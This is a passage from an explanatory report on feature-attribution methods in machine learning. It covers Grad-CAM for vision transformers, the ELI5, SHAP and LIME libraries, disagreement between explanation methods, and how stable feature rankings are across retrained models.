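Other variants avoid gradients, which describe only the effect of a slight change and can be close to zero even when a region matters. Score-CAM, for example, masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the map's weight, while Ablation-CAM removes each map and measures how far the score falls. Both need many runs of the network. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, lists low resolution and uncertain faithfulness as recurring weaknesses of the gradient-based methods. It also finds that researchers often measure faithfulness in ways that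 make their results hard to compare.

### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM remains a standard baseline for new methods. It relies on convolutional feature maps as well as gradients, so *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes a variant that adapts to each image, is too broad in describing Grad-CAM as applicable to any differentiable network. Many current image models are vision transformers, which have gradients but no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes information between tokens in its layers.

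To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a user has to choose a layer and a set of values within it, arrange the tokens in the order of the image patches, and treat each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible combinations of such choices for one standard model. They computed heatmaps for many of these combinations, using a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some heatmaps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

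Applying Grad-CAM to the last layer, as is usually advised, can produce a nearly blank heatmap in many vision transformers. These models classify an image from one additional token that does not correspond to any patch. After the last mixing step, the patch tokens no longer affect the class score, so their gradients are zero. Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible heatmaps, but a plausible heatmap is not necessarily faithful, and a researcher who can choose among a hundred heatmaps may pick the one that looks best.

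Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, only 26 justified the adaptation or cited work that did. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Most of the 175 used the heatmaps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a larger method and 17 used them for measurement, where an unreported choice of adaptation can change the results.

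In some models that combine images and text, a user can compute a separate heatmap for each word of a caption. Wall and colleagues found that both the word and the layer can substantially change which region the heatmap highlights. A heatmap for the word "dog" shows which patches support the match between the image and the text, not why a classifier chose the class "dog".

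## What does ELI5 do, and how far can one set of tools serve every model?

ELI5 provides explanation methods for many kinds of model through two functions. `show_weights` describes the whole model, and `show_prediction` explains a single output. According to ELI5's documentation, each function checks the model's type and calls code written for that type. The result comes in a common format, which the library can display as a web page, plain text or a table. Users can therefore switch to another type of model without learning new commands, but the formula behind the numbers may change.

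### One command, several formulas

For a linear model, `show_weights` lists each feature's coefficient. `show_prediction` multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value and lists the products with the model's constant, so the list adds up to the output. The earlier house-price model adds 2,000 dollars per square metre to a constant of 50,000 dollars, so ELI5 attributes 260,000 dollars to the area of a 130-square-metre flat. SHAP attributes 60,000 dollars to the same area, because it compares the flat with an average one of 100 square metres. ELI5 in effect compares it with a flat of zero square metres. Zero is a sensible baseline for word counts, where it means the word is absent, but not for floor areas.

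For a decision tree, `show_prediction` follows the input's path from the root to a leaf. ELI5's documentation page *scikit-learn* explains that a feature's contribution is the change in the output from one node to the next. This is the Saabas method, the older shortcut that Tree SHAP was meant to improve on. An analyst who runs both libraries on the earlier loan tree therefore gets opposite rankings, with debts first in ELI5 and income first in Tree SHAP's path-dependent mode, even though both lists add up correctly.

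The meaning of `show_weights` output also depends on the model. For a random forest, it shows importances, which have no sign. scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, computes them from the training data by measuring how much the splits on a feature reduce impurity, the mixture of different outcomes within a node. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that this measure favours features with many distinct values and can rank a useless feature highly if the model has overfitted. For models from the CatBoost library, ELI5 shows only importances and cannot explain single predictions.

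### Checking the surrogate behind a LIME explanation

For text classifiers that ELI5 does not support directly, it provides TextExplainer, its own version of LIME. ELI5's *TextExplainer* demonstrates the tool on a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into four topics. The classifier first compresses each message into 100 numbers, so none of its internal weights corresponds to a single word. The classifier gave a message about kidney stones a 0.995 probability of belonging to the medical group. TextExplainer deleted random words to make 5,000 altered copies of the message, ran the classifier on them and fitted a surrogate model to the results. Deleting "kidney", "stones", "medication" and three other words highlighted by the explanation lowered the probability to 0.376, so the explanation had found words that affected the prediction.

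The LIME library normally fits a regression to the model's probabilities. ELI5's TextExplainer fits a simple classifier instead, so its scores are on a log-odds scale, and a word's scores from the two libraries are not comparable.

TextExplainer also tests the surrogate on altered copies that it did not use for fitting. It reports how often the surrogate picks the same class as the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities that is 0 for a perfect match. Both give more weight to copies close to the original. The tutorial applies these checks to three classifiers:

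| Classifier to explain | How the copies differ from the message | Agreement on the class | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup classifier | Words deleted | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Artificial rule: odd text length or the word "medication" | Words deleted | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Classifier that reads pieces of 4 or 5 characters | Words deleted | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| The same | Characters deleted, 5,000 copies | 0.56 | 0.22 |
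| The same | Characters deleted, 50,000 copies | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| The same | At most three characters replaced | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The check works for the artificial rule. The surrogate found "medication" but could not represent the length of the text, and both agreement and divergence were poor. When the tutorial added odd and even length as features, agreement rose to 1.00 and divergence fell to 0.02.

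It works much less well for the character-based classifier. When the software deletes whole words, the divergence is as low as in the first row, even though the surrogate describes words and the classifier reads fragments of words. The test could not reveal this mismatch because no copy contained half a word. Deleting single characters suits this classifier better, but explaining one message with 50,000 copies took longer than training the classifier. In the last row, almost every copy still looked medical, so the surrogate could pick the right class every time without learning much about the probabilities. A good fit therefore shows only that the surrogate matches the model on the kind of copies the software made, although a poor fit is still a reason to reject an explanation.

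### Permutation importance

ELI5's other model-agnostic method needs a dataset with known outcomes. Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when one feature no longer carries any information:

1. Measure the model's performance on the dataset, for instance its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the values of one column among the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the performance again, then repeat with new shuffles.
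4. Subtract the average shuffled performance from the original.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90, and three shuffles of the income column reduce it to 0.82, 0.84 and 0.80. The average is 0.82, so the importance of income is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. The spread of the three results roughly indicates how noisy this score is.

Shuffling a column keeps its values realistic but breaks their connection to the outcome. ELI5's *Permutation Importance* says that the alternative, deleting the column and training a new model, takes much longer and shows what may be important in the dataset rather than what this particular model uses.

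The result is global because it compares performance over many rows. The 0.08 does not show which applicants' predictions changed, whether a high income raised or lowered their predicted risk, or even how many predictions changed. If a shuffle turned 50 correct predictions into wrong ones and 50 wrong ones into correct ones, the importance would be zero even though 100 predictions had changed.

Importances are not shares of the model's performance either. In an example from scikit-learn, a linear model accounts for 35.6% of the variation in diabetes progression among patients it was not trained on, an R² of 0.356. Shuffling one feature at a time lowers R² by 0.204 for a blood measurement, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. These four drops add up to 0.524, more than the model's entire R². Importances also depend on the performance measure. With percentage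 error instead of R², the importance of sex is no longer clearly distinguishable from noise.

When run on the training data, the method shows what the model relies on, including patterns that hold only in that data. Running it on held-out data instead shows which features help with new cases.

### How duplicate columns hide each other

Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome perfectly from one column, which is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. Shuffling the column reduces the accuracy from 1 to about 0.5, so its importance is about 0.5. If we add an exact copy of the column and the model answers "yes" when either column is 1, its predictions on unshuffled data stay the same. But when one column is shuffled, the model is wrong only if the intact column is 0 and the shuffled one is 1, which happens in about a quarter of cases. Each column's importance is now about 0.25. With three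 identical columns and a majority vote, the two intact columns always form the majority, so shuffling the third changes no predictions and each column has an importance of zero.

The same thing happens in real data. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies breast tumours with 97% accuracy on test data, but shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 1.2 percentage points. These small drops don't mean that all the features are unimportant. ELI5's documentation similarly warns against removing every feature below a threshold, because a whole group of correlated features can fall below it together.

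The scikit-learn example groups the features by correlation, keeps one from each group and trains a new forest, which again reaches 97%. The new forest's importances are easier to interpret, but they describe that forest rather than the original. Another option is to keep the original model and shuffle a whole group of columns together. Seldon's explanation library, Alibi, allows this, according to *alibi.explainers.permutation_importance*. Shuffling both copies in the two-column example would give the group an importance of 0.5.

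Alibi also gives the result as a ratio by default, while scikit-learn gives a difference, so a useless feature scores 1 in Alibi and 0 in scikit-learn. In the loan example, the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.82 before and after shuffling differ by 0.08 but have a ratio of about 1.10. The default number of shuffles is 50 in Alibi and only five in an older version of ELI5.

### What a token probability is not

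In April 2025, ELI5 gained a display for large language models. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. ELI5's *OpenAI* page describes the display, which connects to OpenAI's software and colours likely tokens green and unlikely ones red.

ELI5's tutorial *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions* demonstrates the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It gave the model a description of a table lamp and asked for the material, colour and price, among other things. The description named the metal but not the price. The model assigned a very high probability to "metal" and a much lower one to its price of 150 dollars. When asked for two answers at once, it gave prices of 199.99 and 165 dollars.

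This display is useful for spotting guesses, but it is not feature attribution, because it scores the tokens of the answer rather than the words of the prompt. A low probability for "150" does not show whether the model produced that figure because of the Danish designer, the metal or the word "elegant". Finding out would require changing the prompt and checking whether the price changed.

The probability is not always a good measure of the model's confidence in a claim, either. When the tutorial prompted the model to discuss the price before answering, the model wrote a range of $150 to $300, settled on $225, and repeated that figure in the final answer with very high probability. That probability measured how likely the model was to repeat the number it had just written, even though the number was a guess.

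ELI5 gained its language-model display when releases resumed in 2025. Mikhail Korobov and Konstantin Lopuhin, whom PythonFix's *eli5 0.16.0* lists as the library's authors, released nothing between May 2022 and March 2025. Three versions then appeared within a month, ending with 0.16.0 on 20 April 2025, according to the *eli5* page on piwheels, a service that distributes Python packages. Version 0.16.0 was still the latest on piwheels in May 2026. ELI5's *Changelog* records that it brought Grad-CAM to current versions of the Keras and TensorFlow libraries. The documentation's overview still restricts Grad-CAM to a TensorFlow version from before 2020, so users have to check the changelog as well as the manual.

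### SHAP's common interface

ELI5 displays whatever quantity suits the model, while SHAP is designed to give every model the same kind of score. An analyst first builds a SHAP explainer from a model and a masker, the component that hides features. The masker can be a set of background rows for a table, and SHAP has other maskers for images and text. The analyst then passes inputs to the explainer and gets back an explanation object, which holds the scores, the baseline output and the inputs. The library's plots all read this object, so the same beeswarm plot works for a linear model and for a forest.

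SHAP's documentation describes two further settings. The link determines the units of the scores, and the algorithm determines how the library estimates them. By default, the algorithm is set to "auto", and SHAP chooses one based on the model and the masker.

SHAP is much more active than ELI5 or the original LIME library. Its *Release notes* list version 0.52.0 from 28 May 2026, after releases in November 2025 and March 2026. A release candidate for 0.53.0 followed. According to SHAP's announcement, it removes two large software dependencies and adds support for test versions of Python 3.15.

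Other toolkits overlap with ELI5. Captum applies mainly gradient-based methods to neural networks written in PyTorch, so most of it is model-specific. InterpretML combines post hoc methods with models that people can read directly. Alibi includes Tree SHAP and, according to Seldon's documentation, has an option to add up the scores for a category such as occupation, a step that general interfaces tend to leave to the user. Many models store such a category as a set of yes-or-no columns, each of which would otherwise get its own score. Patel, working with census data, notes that occupation alone would have received 15 scores.

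### What one call can hide

An analyst can get a SHAP plot from a few lines of code without choosing the units, the estimator or how many features may receive a score. The plot may not show which choices the software made.

The choice of units can greatly change the scores. In the sentiment example, the SHAP scores for "not good" were −0.45 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", in units of probability. Converting the model's four outputs to log-odds before calculating the scores gives −2.22 and +0.83. Both pairs are correct, but a reader who took 0.83 for a probability would think that "good" had raised the output by 83 percentage points. With three or more features, changing the units can also change how the features rank.

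By default, Tree SHAP explains a model's "raw" output, which, according to SHAP's documentation, varies by model. This output is in log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but is a probability for a scikit-learn forest. Two teams using the same function on the same data could therefore publish plots with incompatible scales.

Even two sets of scores in log-odds may have different baselines. Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99 for the two background rows. Kernel SHAP with a log-odds link averages the probabilities first, which gives 0.745, or 1.07 in log-odds. Tree SHAP averages the log-odds directly and gets 2.30. The two sets of scores therefore add up to different totals, although the model, input and background are the same.

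SHAP's automatic choice of estimator depends on how the analyst passes in the model. If SHAP receives a tree ensemble as an object, it can recognise the type and run Tree SHAP. If it receives only the ensemble's prediction function, it uses a general estimator that treats the model as a black box. For an XGBoost classifier, this small change in the code can replace exact scores in log-odds with estimated scores in probability.

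A masker can also change the definition of the score without changing how the plots look. If the user tells SHAP to group correlated features, it considers only some subsets of features and returns Owen values, a relative of Shapley values that divides the credit first among groups and then within them.

Even when the user supplies the background data, SHAP may use only part of it. Version 0.52.0 added a message for when the library samples the background rows, but Python does not display messages of that type by default.

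### Defaults that change between versions

Kernel SHAP can set the scores of weaker features to zero before it estimates the rest. According to SHAP's documentation, version 0.47.0 (March 2025) changed the default rule for doing so. The old rule removed features only if the software had evaluated less than 20% of all feature subsets. The new rule keeps ten features regardless of the total number.

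A model with 12 features has 4,096 feature subsets, and the default budget of 2 × 12 + 2,048 = 2,072 evaluations covers about half of them. The old default for feature selection therefore removed nothing, while the new one gives at least two features a score of exactly zero. A reader may conclude that the model ignores them. Patel, whose model had 12 features, turned the selection off, partly because zeros create ties in a ranking.

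An earlier change can cause a more confusing error. Before version 0.45.0, SHAP returned a list of score tables for a classifier with several classes, one table per class. It now returns a single array, indexed first by data row. Old code that selects the second item used to get the scores for the second class, but now gets those for the second data row. The program may keep running without an error message.

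Some updates correct the scores. Version 0.47.1 fixed wrong SHAP values for tree models with missing data, and 0.52.0 fixed the GPU version of Tree SHAP, which had sent missing values down the wrong branch for XGBoost models. A published score is therefore hard to reproduce or check without knowing the library version, as well as the units, background data and estimator.

### Why a LIME slope and a SHAP value are not comparable

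Even if all these settings are known, scores from different methods may measure different things. Take the house-price model again, and suppose that floor areas in the training data have a standard deviation of 25 square metres. LIME can describe a numerical feature either by its range or, if the user turns the ranges off, by a slope. Patel explains that such a slope is the change in the output per standard deviation of the feature. Here are the scores for the area of two flats, in dollars:

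| Method | 130 m² flat | 80 m² flat | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, linear model | +260,000 | +160,000 | The contribution compared with an area of zero |
| SHAP | +60,000 | −40,000 | The contribution compared with the average area |
| LIME without ranges | about +50,000 | about +50,000 | The effect of 25 more square metres |

For the smaller flat, SHAP gives a negative score because the flat's small size makes it cheaper than average, while LIME gives a positive score because the flat would cost more if it were larger. Both scores correctly describe the model, which is a straight line, but a study that treated opposite signs as a disagreement would count one here.

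Patel compared the sizes of the scores in a real model by dividing each score by the sum of the absolute scores in the same explanation. This removes the units, but one method's score is still a slope and the other's a difference from an average.

### Large language models

Large language models fit the common interface poorly because they have no fixed list of features and their output is not a number. Before applying SHAP or LIME, the user has to define the features and a numeric score for the output.

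The features might be the prompt's tokens, words or sentences, or whole documents the user attached. Tokens are the obvious choice for software, but a score for half a word is hard to interpret. Larger units are easier to read, though a sentence's score does not generally equal the sum of the scores its words would get, because grouping changes which combinations the method tests. Choosing what to put in place of a hidden word is also a problem, because a prompt with random gaps is an unusual input and the model may respond to the gaps, for instance by producing a request for clarification.

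An analyst can turn an answer into a number by keeping the original answer fixed and computing its probability under each altered prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. If deleting a word from the prompt reduces only the second token's probability, to 0.1, the product falls to 0.072. Most methods would use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, so the analyst can see that the entire change came from the second token. For a long answer, the analyst can explain each token separately or explain the total. A prompt word that matters greatly for one token may hardly affect the total.

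This approach requires the probability of a given text, which the model may not have written itself. The interface described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returned probabilities only for the tokens the model had just written and up to five alternatives at each position. This is enough for a one-word answer such as "yes" or "no". For longer answers, the model may write something different after the prompt changes, and the results then no longer include the probability of the original wording. According to ELI5's tutorial, few services provide token probabilities in a suitable format.

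The other way is to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar that answer is to the original one. This works on any model, but the scores depend on the measure of similarity as well as on the model. Answers can also vary at random. In the lamp example, two answers to the same prompt differed by 35 dollars, so a similar difference after deleting a word would not show that the word had any effect.

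The computation required rises steeply with the length of the prompt. By default, Kernel SHAP would run the model 4,048 times to score the tokens in a 1,000-token prompt, processing about 4 million tokens in total. A 10,000-token prompt would take 22,048 runs and about 220 million tokens. That is only about two runs per token, far fewer than the ten per feature in the accuracy tests described earlier. The current default would also give all but ten tokens a score of zero. If the user divides the long prompt into ten parts, 1,024 runs cover every combination and give exact scores, but only for the parts. Gradient-based methods need far fewer runs, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

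Models that reason in writing before they answer create another difficulty. In the lamp example, the model wrote "225" in its analysis before it gave the final price. If an analyst keeps that analysis fixed and deletes words from the product description, the price will probably stay at 225, and every deleted word will appear unimportant. If the model writes a new analysis each time, the words can affect the price again, but each run takes longer and the results vary more. The same word can therefore score near zero or high, depending on whether the analyst treats the model's reasoning as part of the input or part of the output.

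## Do the scores stay the same across methods and retrained models?

Scores often change when someone switches attribution methods, changes how a feature is recorded, or retrains the model. Such a change is not always an error, because two methods may measure different things and a retrained model may use its features differently.

### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared between methods. They counted methods as disagreeing if they gave different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs.

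The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal and return these top four features, with a plus for features that raise the predicted risk:

| Position | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debts (+) | debts (−) |
| 2 | income (−) | income (−) |
| 3 | age (−) | savings (−) |
| 4 | savings (−) | years in job (−) |

Three of the four features are on both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position (debts and income), which gives 0.5. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign (income and savings), which also gives 0.5. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, which only income has, so it is 0.25. The other two measures compare how the methods order any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation falls to −1 if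 the orders are reversed, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features than on the COMPAS data with seven. For a classifier of news articles, signed rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers drew enough samples that more would hardly have changed the scores.

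LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both scored whole outlined regions, probably few per photograph, which makes agreement easier. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure a slope, while the other two measure a contribution relative to a baseline. LIME and SHAP gave opposite signs for the small flat in the previous section because of this same difference.

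Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same baseline, value function and way of generating perturbations. They advise analysts to first check that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features.

More recent work adds examples of disagreement but not a better estimate of how common it is. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) displayed Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME scores for one random forest next to rules extracted from its trees. They found discrepancies between the rules and the scores in both credit and weather data, but judged agreement by eye.

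### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

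Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. If a model really relied on those features, choosing the more plausible explanation would hide the problem.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper prominently reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of the 14 people.

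### Changing how a feature is recorded

In the study of rounded ages described earlier, Patel compared how rounding affected Kernel SHAP and LIME. Patel tried three different numbers of bins, each with both equal widths and roughly equal numbers of people, for six settings in total. With three equally wide bins, for example, everyone under about 41 received an age of 29.2.

As a control, Patel also reran each method on the unrounded data with different random seeds, to measure how much the scores moved without any change to the data.

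| | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in which rounding typically moved the age score more than a rerun did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Movement from rounding, relative to a rerun | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| Typical rank correlation between two runs on unrounded data | 0.997 | 0.944 |

Without the control, rounding would have appeared to change LIME's scores in all six settings. In most of them, the change was no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs.

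Rounding also moved LIME's age score less in absolute terms, with SHAP's score moving 3 to 14 times as far on a common scale. This doesn't prove that LIME is more reliable. Because of completeness, a change in the prediction must appear somewhere in SHAP's scores, whereas LIME's surrogate can absorb it in the intercept. LIME also fits a straight line to a model that now responds to age in steps, which may smooth the steps away. Patel could not determine which explanation was right.

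The main limitation is that rounding changes the age the model receives, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the recording format from that of a different input. The experiment also covers only one model, one rounded feature and 120 people.

Whether these changes matter depends on how people use the scores. A reader who wants only a shortlist would notice no difference, because in every setting the typical person's top three features stayed the same and the median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979. With three equally wide bins, however, SHAP's age score typically moved by about 5% of the total of all absolute scores, which could matter to someone comparing age with occupation. Rank correlations alone would not show this change, and neither would LIME's R², whose median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout.

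### Why one ranking cannot fit every retrained model

Suppose a lender trains a credit model on annual income and the ratio of debts to income, which are strongly correlated. Retraining with a different random seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on the other feature. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such a case no ranking of the features can have all of these properties:

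- It is faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- It is stable: the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It ranks every feature: for any two features, it puts one above the other.

To prove this, suppose model A gives income a higher score than the debt ratio, and model B does the reverse. A ranking of every feature has to put one above the other. If it puts income higher, stability requires the same order for model B, but faithfulness to model B requires the debt ratio to be higher. If it puts the debt ratio higher, it contradicts model A in the same way.

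This argument doesn't depend on SHAP, so a better attribution formula has the same conflict if its scores still order the two features differently in the two models. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the result matters in practice only if retraining produces such pairs of models.

Retraining a model is likely to shift credit between features that carry similar information. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them in a model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct the remaining error, can amplify a small initial difference. The feature used by the first tree accounts for much of the information the two share, which leaves less for the other to explain. Lasso may keep one feature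 and give the other a weight of zero. In a random forest, however, each tree trains separately, so the credit should even out as the number of trees grows.

For boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive an idealised ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two scores, where ρ is the correlation. The ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their experiments, the first feature received only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the others, depending on tree depth, so the formula is a rough guide at best.

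### How often do rankings flip?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they computed a flip rate, which is the share of models that put the pair in the less common order and so can't exceed 50%. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%.

A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one such pair, so the survey doesn't show that most rankings are unreliable from top to bottom. Datasets with many features also have more pairs that could flip. Of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features, 40 were unstable, compared with 12 of the other 34.

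Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because testing 20 models often fails to detect a pair whose true flip rate is close to 10%. But chance can also inflate the figure. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily count as unstable by chance.

Some pairs flip almost as often as possible, such as two measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, which had a correlation of 0.98 and changed order in 48% of cases. Some of the instability in this test came from using different patients for each model's training and evaluation. When all models used the same patients, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

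High correlation alone does not cause flips. Another pair in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, no correlated pair was unstable.

Caraker and colleagues give a hypothetical credit example in which income could rank first in roughly half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half. When they simulated such data with a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped in 8% of cases. Explanations for individual applicants can be less stable. In another simulation, with five correlated kinds of income, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models supplied the scores for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants. This matters where a lender must give reasons.

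Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons of SHAP scores from models that had reached the same decision. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them, and agreement was much lower between tree-based and linear models than between models of the same type. Some of this disagreement may reflect different outputs, because SHAP usually explains a model's numerical output rather than its final decision. For example, two models may both label a defendant high-risk, one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%.

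### Is the explainer or the model changing?

To find out why scores vary, an analyst can explain the same prediction several times without retraining the model. If the scores change, the cause is noise in the explainer, such as LIME's random sampling or Kernel SHAP's estimation error, and more samples usually help. If the scores hardly change until the analyst retrains the model, the change probably reflects a real difference between the models.

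Caraker and colleagues ran this check on neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. They counted a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of runs. When they applied Kernel SHAP to one network 20 times with different samples of background data, 11% of pairs were unstable, or 4% with a larger background sample. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

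Stability also depends on the explanation method. In one test on retrained boosted-tree models, 41% of pairs were unstable with Tree SHAP and 91% with permutation importance. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that neither a model nor a method is stable on its own. It cites work on medical images by Arun and colleagues, who found that the most repeatable method on one network performed differently on another.

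### Averaging over models and its price

Computing one model's scores more precisely does not remove the differences between models, so Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance across them. The analyst then divides the average gap in importance between each pair of features by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96. The lender can keep using its original model for predictions.

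Another option is to calculate a confidence interval for each score and refuse to rank features whose intervals overlap. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the approaches compared as follows:

| Approach | Flip rate among ranked pairs | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 18.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Average of 25 models, without ties | 3.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Confidence intervals | 3.1% | about 22 of 40 |

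Intervals leave many questions unanswered, while averaging multiplies the training cost. The number of models needed for a flip rate of 5% is about

2.71 × (spread of the gap between models / average gap)²

If the average gap is half the spread (measured as a standard deviation), 11 models are enough. For the two measurements that flipped in 48% of cases, the gap was only about 0.15 times the spread, so the formula gives about 120 models. With 25 models, their order still flipped in 29.8% of cases. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they probably had only one 50-model average to examine. If two features are exactly interchangeable, no number of models will establish an order, and a tie is the correct result.

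To save computation, an analyst can start with five models and add more only for pairs of features whose order is in doubt. Caraker and colleagues estimate that this takes about 12 models on average. The analyst can also avoid an arbitrary order by reporting one total for a group of correlated features. Deleting the redundant features also removes the problem, but produces a different model and may discard useful information.

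Averaging scores over retrained models suits a researcher who wants a reproducible result, but the average may not explain the decision of the one model a lender uses. If that model is a Lasso regression that kept income and gave the debt ratio a weight of zero, the average might score the two features equally, although changing the debt ratio would not affect any applicant's prediction.

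## Can a correctly computed score mislead about which features matter?

A feature can have an exact Shapley value of zero for a fixed model even though it guarantees the prediction by itself. Using more samples or more retrained models does not help in such a case, because the score is already exact. Whether the score misleads depends on what the reader means by "matters". A feature can matter to the model's output or to the real-world outcome, and SHAP scores can mislead about either.

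### A feature that guarantees the output and scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever *x₁* is 1. If *x₁* is 0, it returns −0.5 when *x₂* is 0 and 1.5 when *x₂* is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), and all four inputs are equally likely.

As long as *x₁* stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever *x₂* is, so anyone who wants a different output has to change *x₁*. Yet the exact SHAP scores are 0 for *x₁* and +0.25 for *x₂*. They follow from the average output for each set of known features:

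| What is known | Inputs still possible | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | 0.75 |
| *x₁* = 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| *x₂* = 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.25 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If *x₁* comes first, it raises the average from 0.75 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes of +0.25 and −0.25 average to zero. *x₂* adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

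The features are independent, so marginal and conditional filling give the same scores. The marginal score of *x₁* is zero because its effects against different baselines cancel. Its score is +0.5 against the baseline (0, 0), −0.5 against (0, 1), and 0 against the other two, which already have *x₁* = 1. The marginal score is the average of these four values.

### Sufficient sets and relevance

Létoffé and colleagues judge the scores by a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only minimal sufficient set is *x₁* alone, so *x₂* is irrelevant.

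Relevance concerns a single prediction, not the model as a whole. For the input (0, 1), the model's output of 1.5 depends on both values, so both features are relevant to that prediction.

Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore point out in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that an attacker who wants to alter a prediction without unnecessary changes never needs to change an irrelevant feature.

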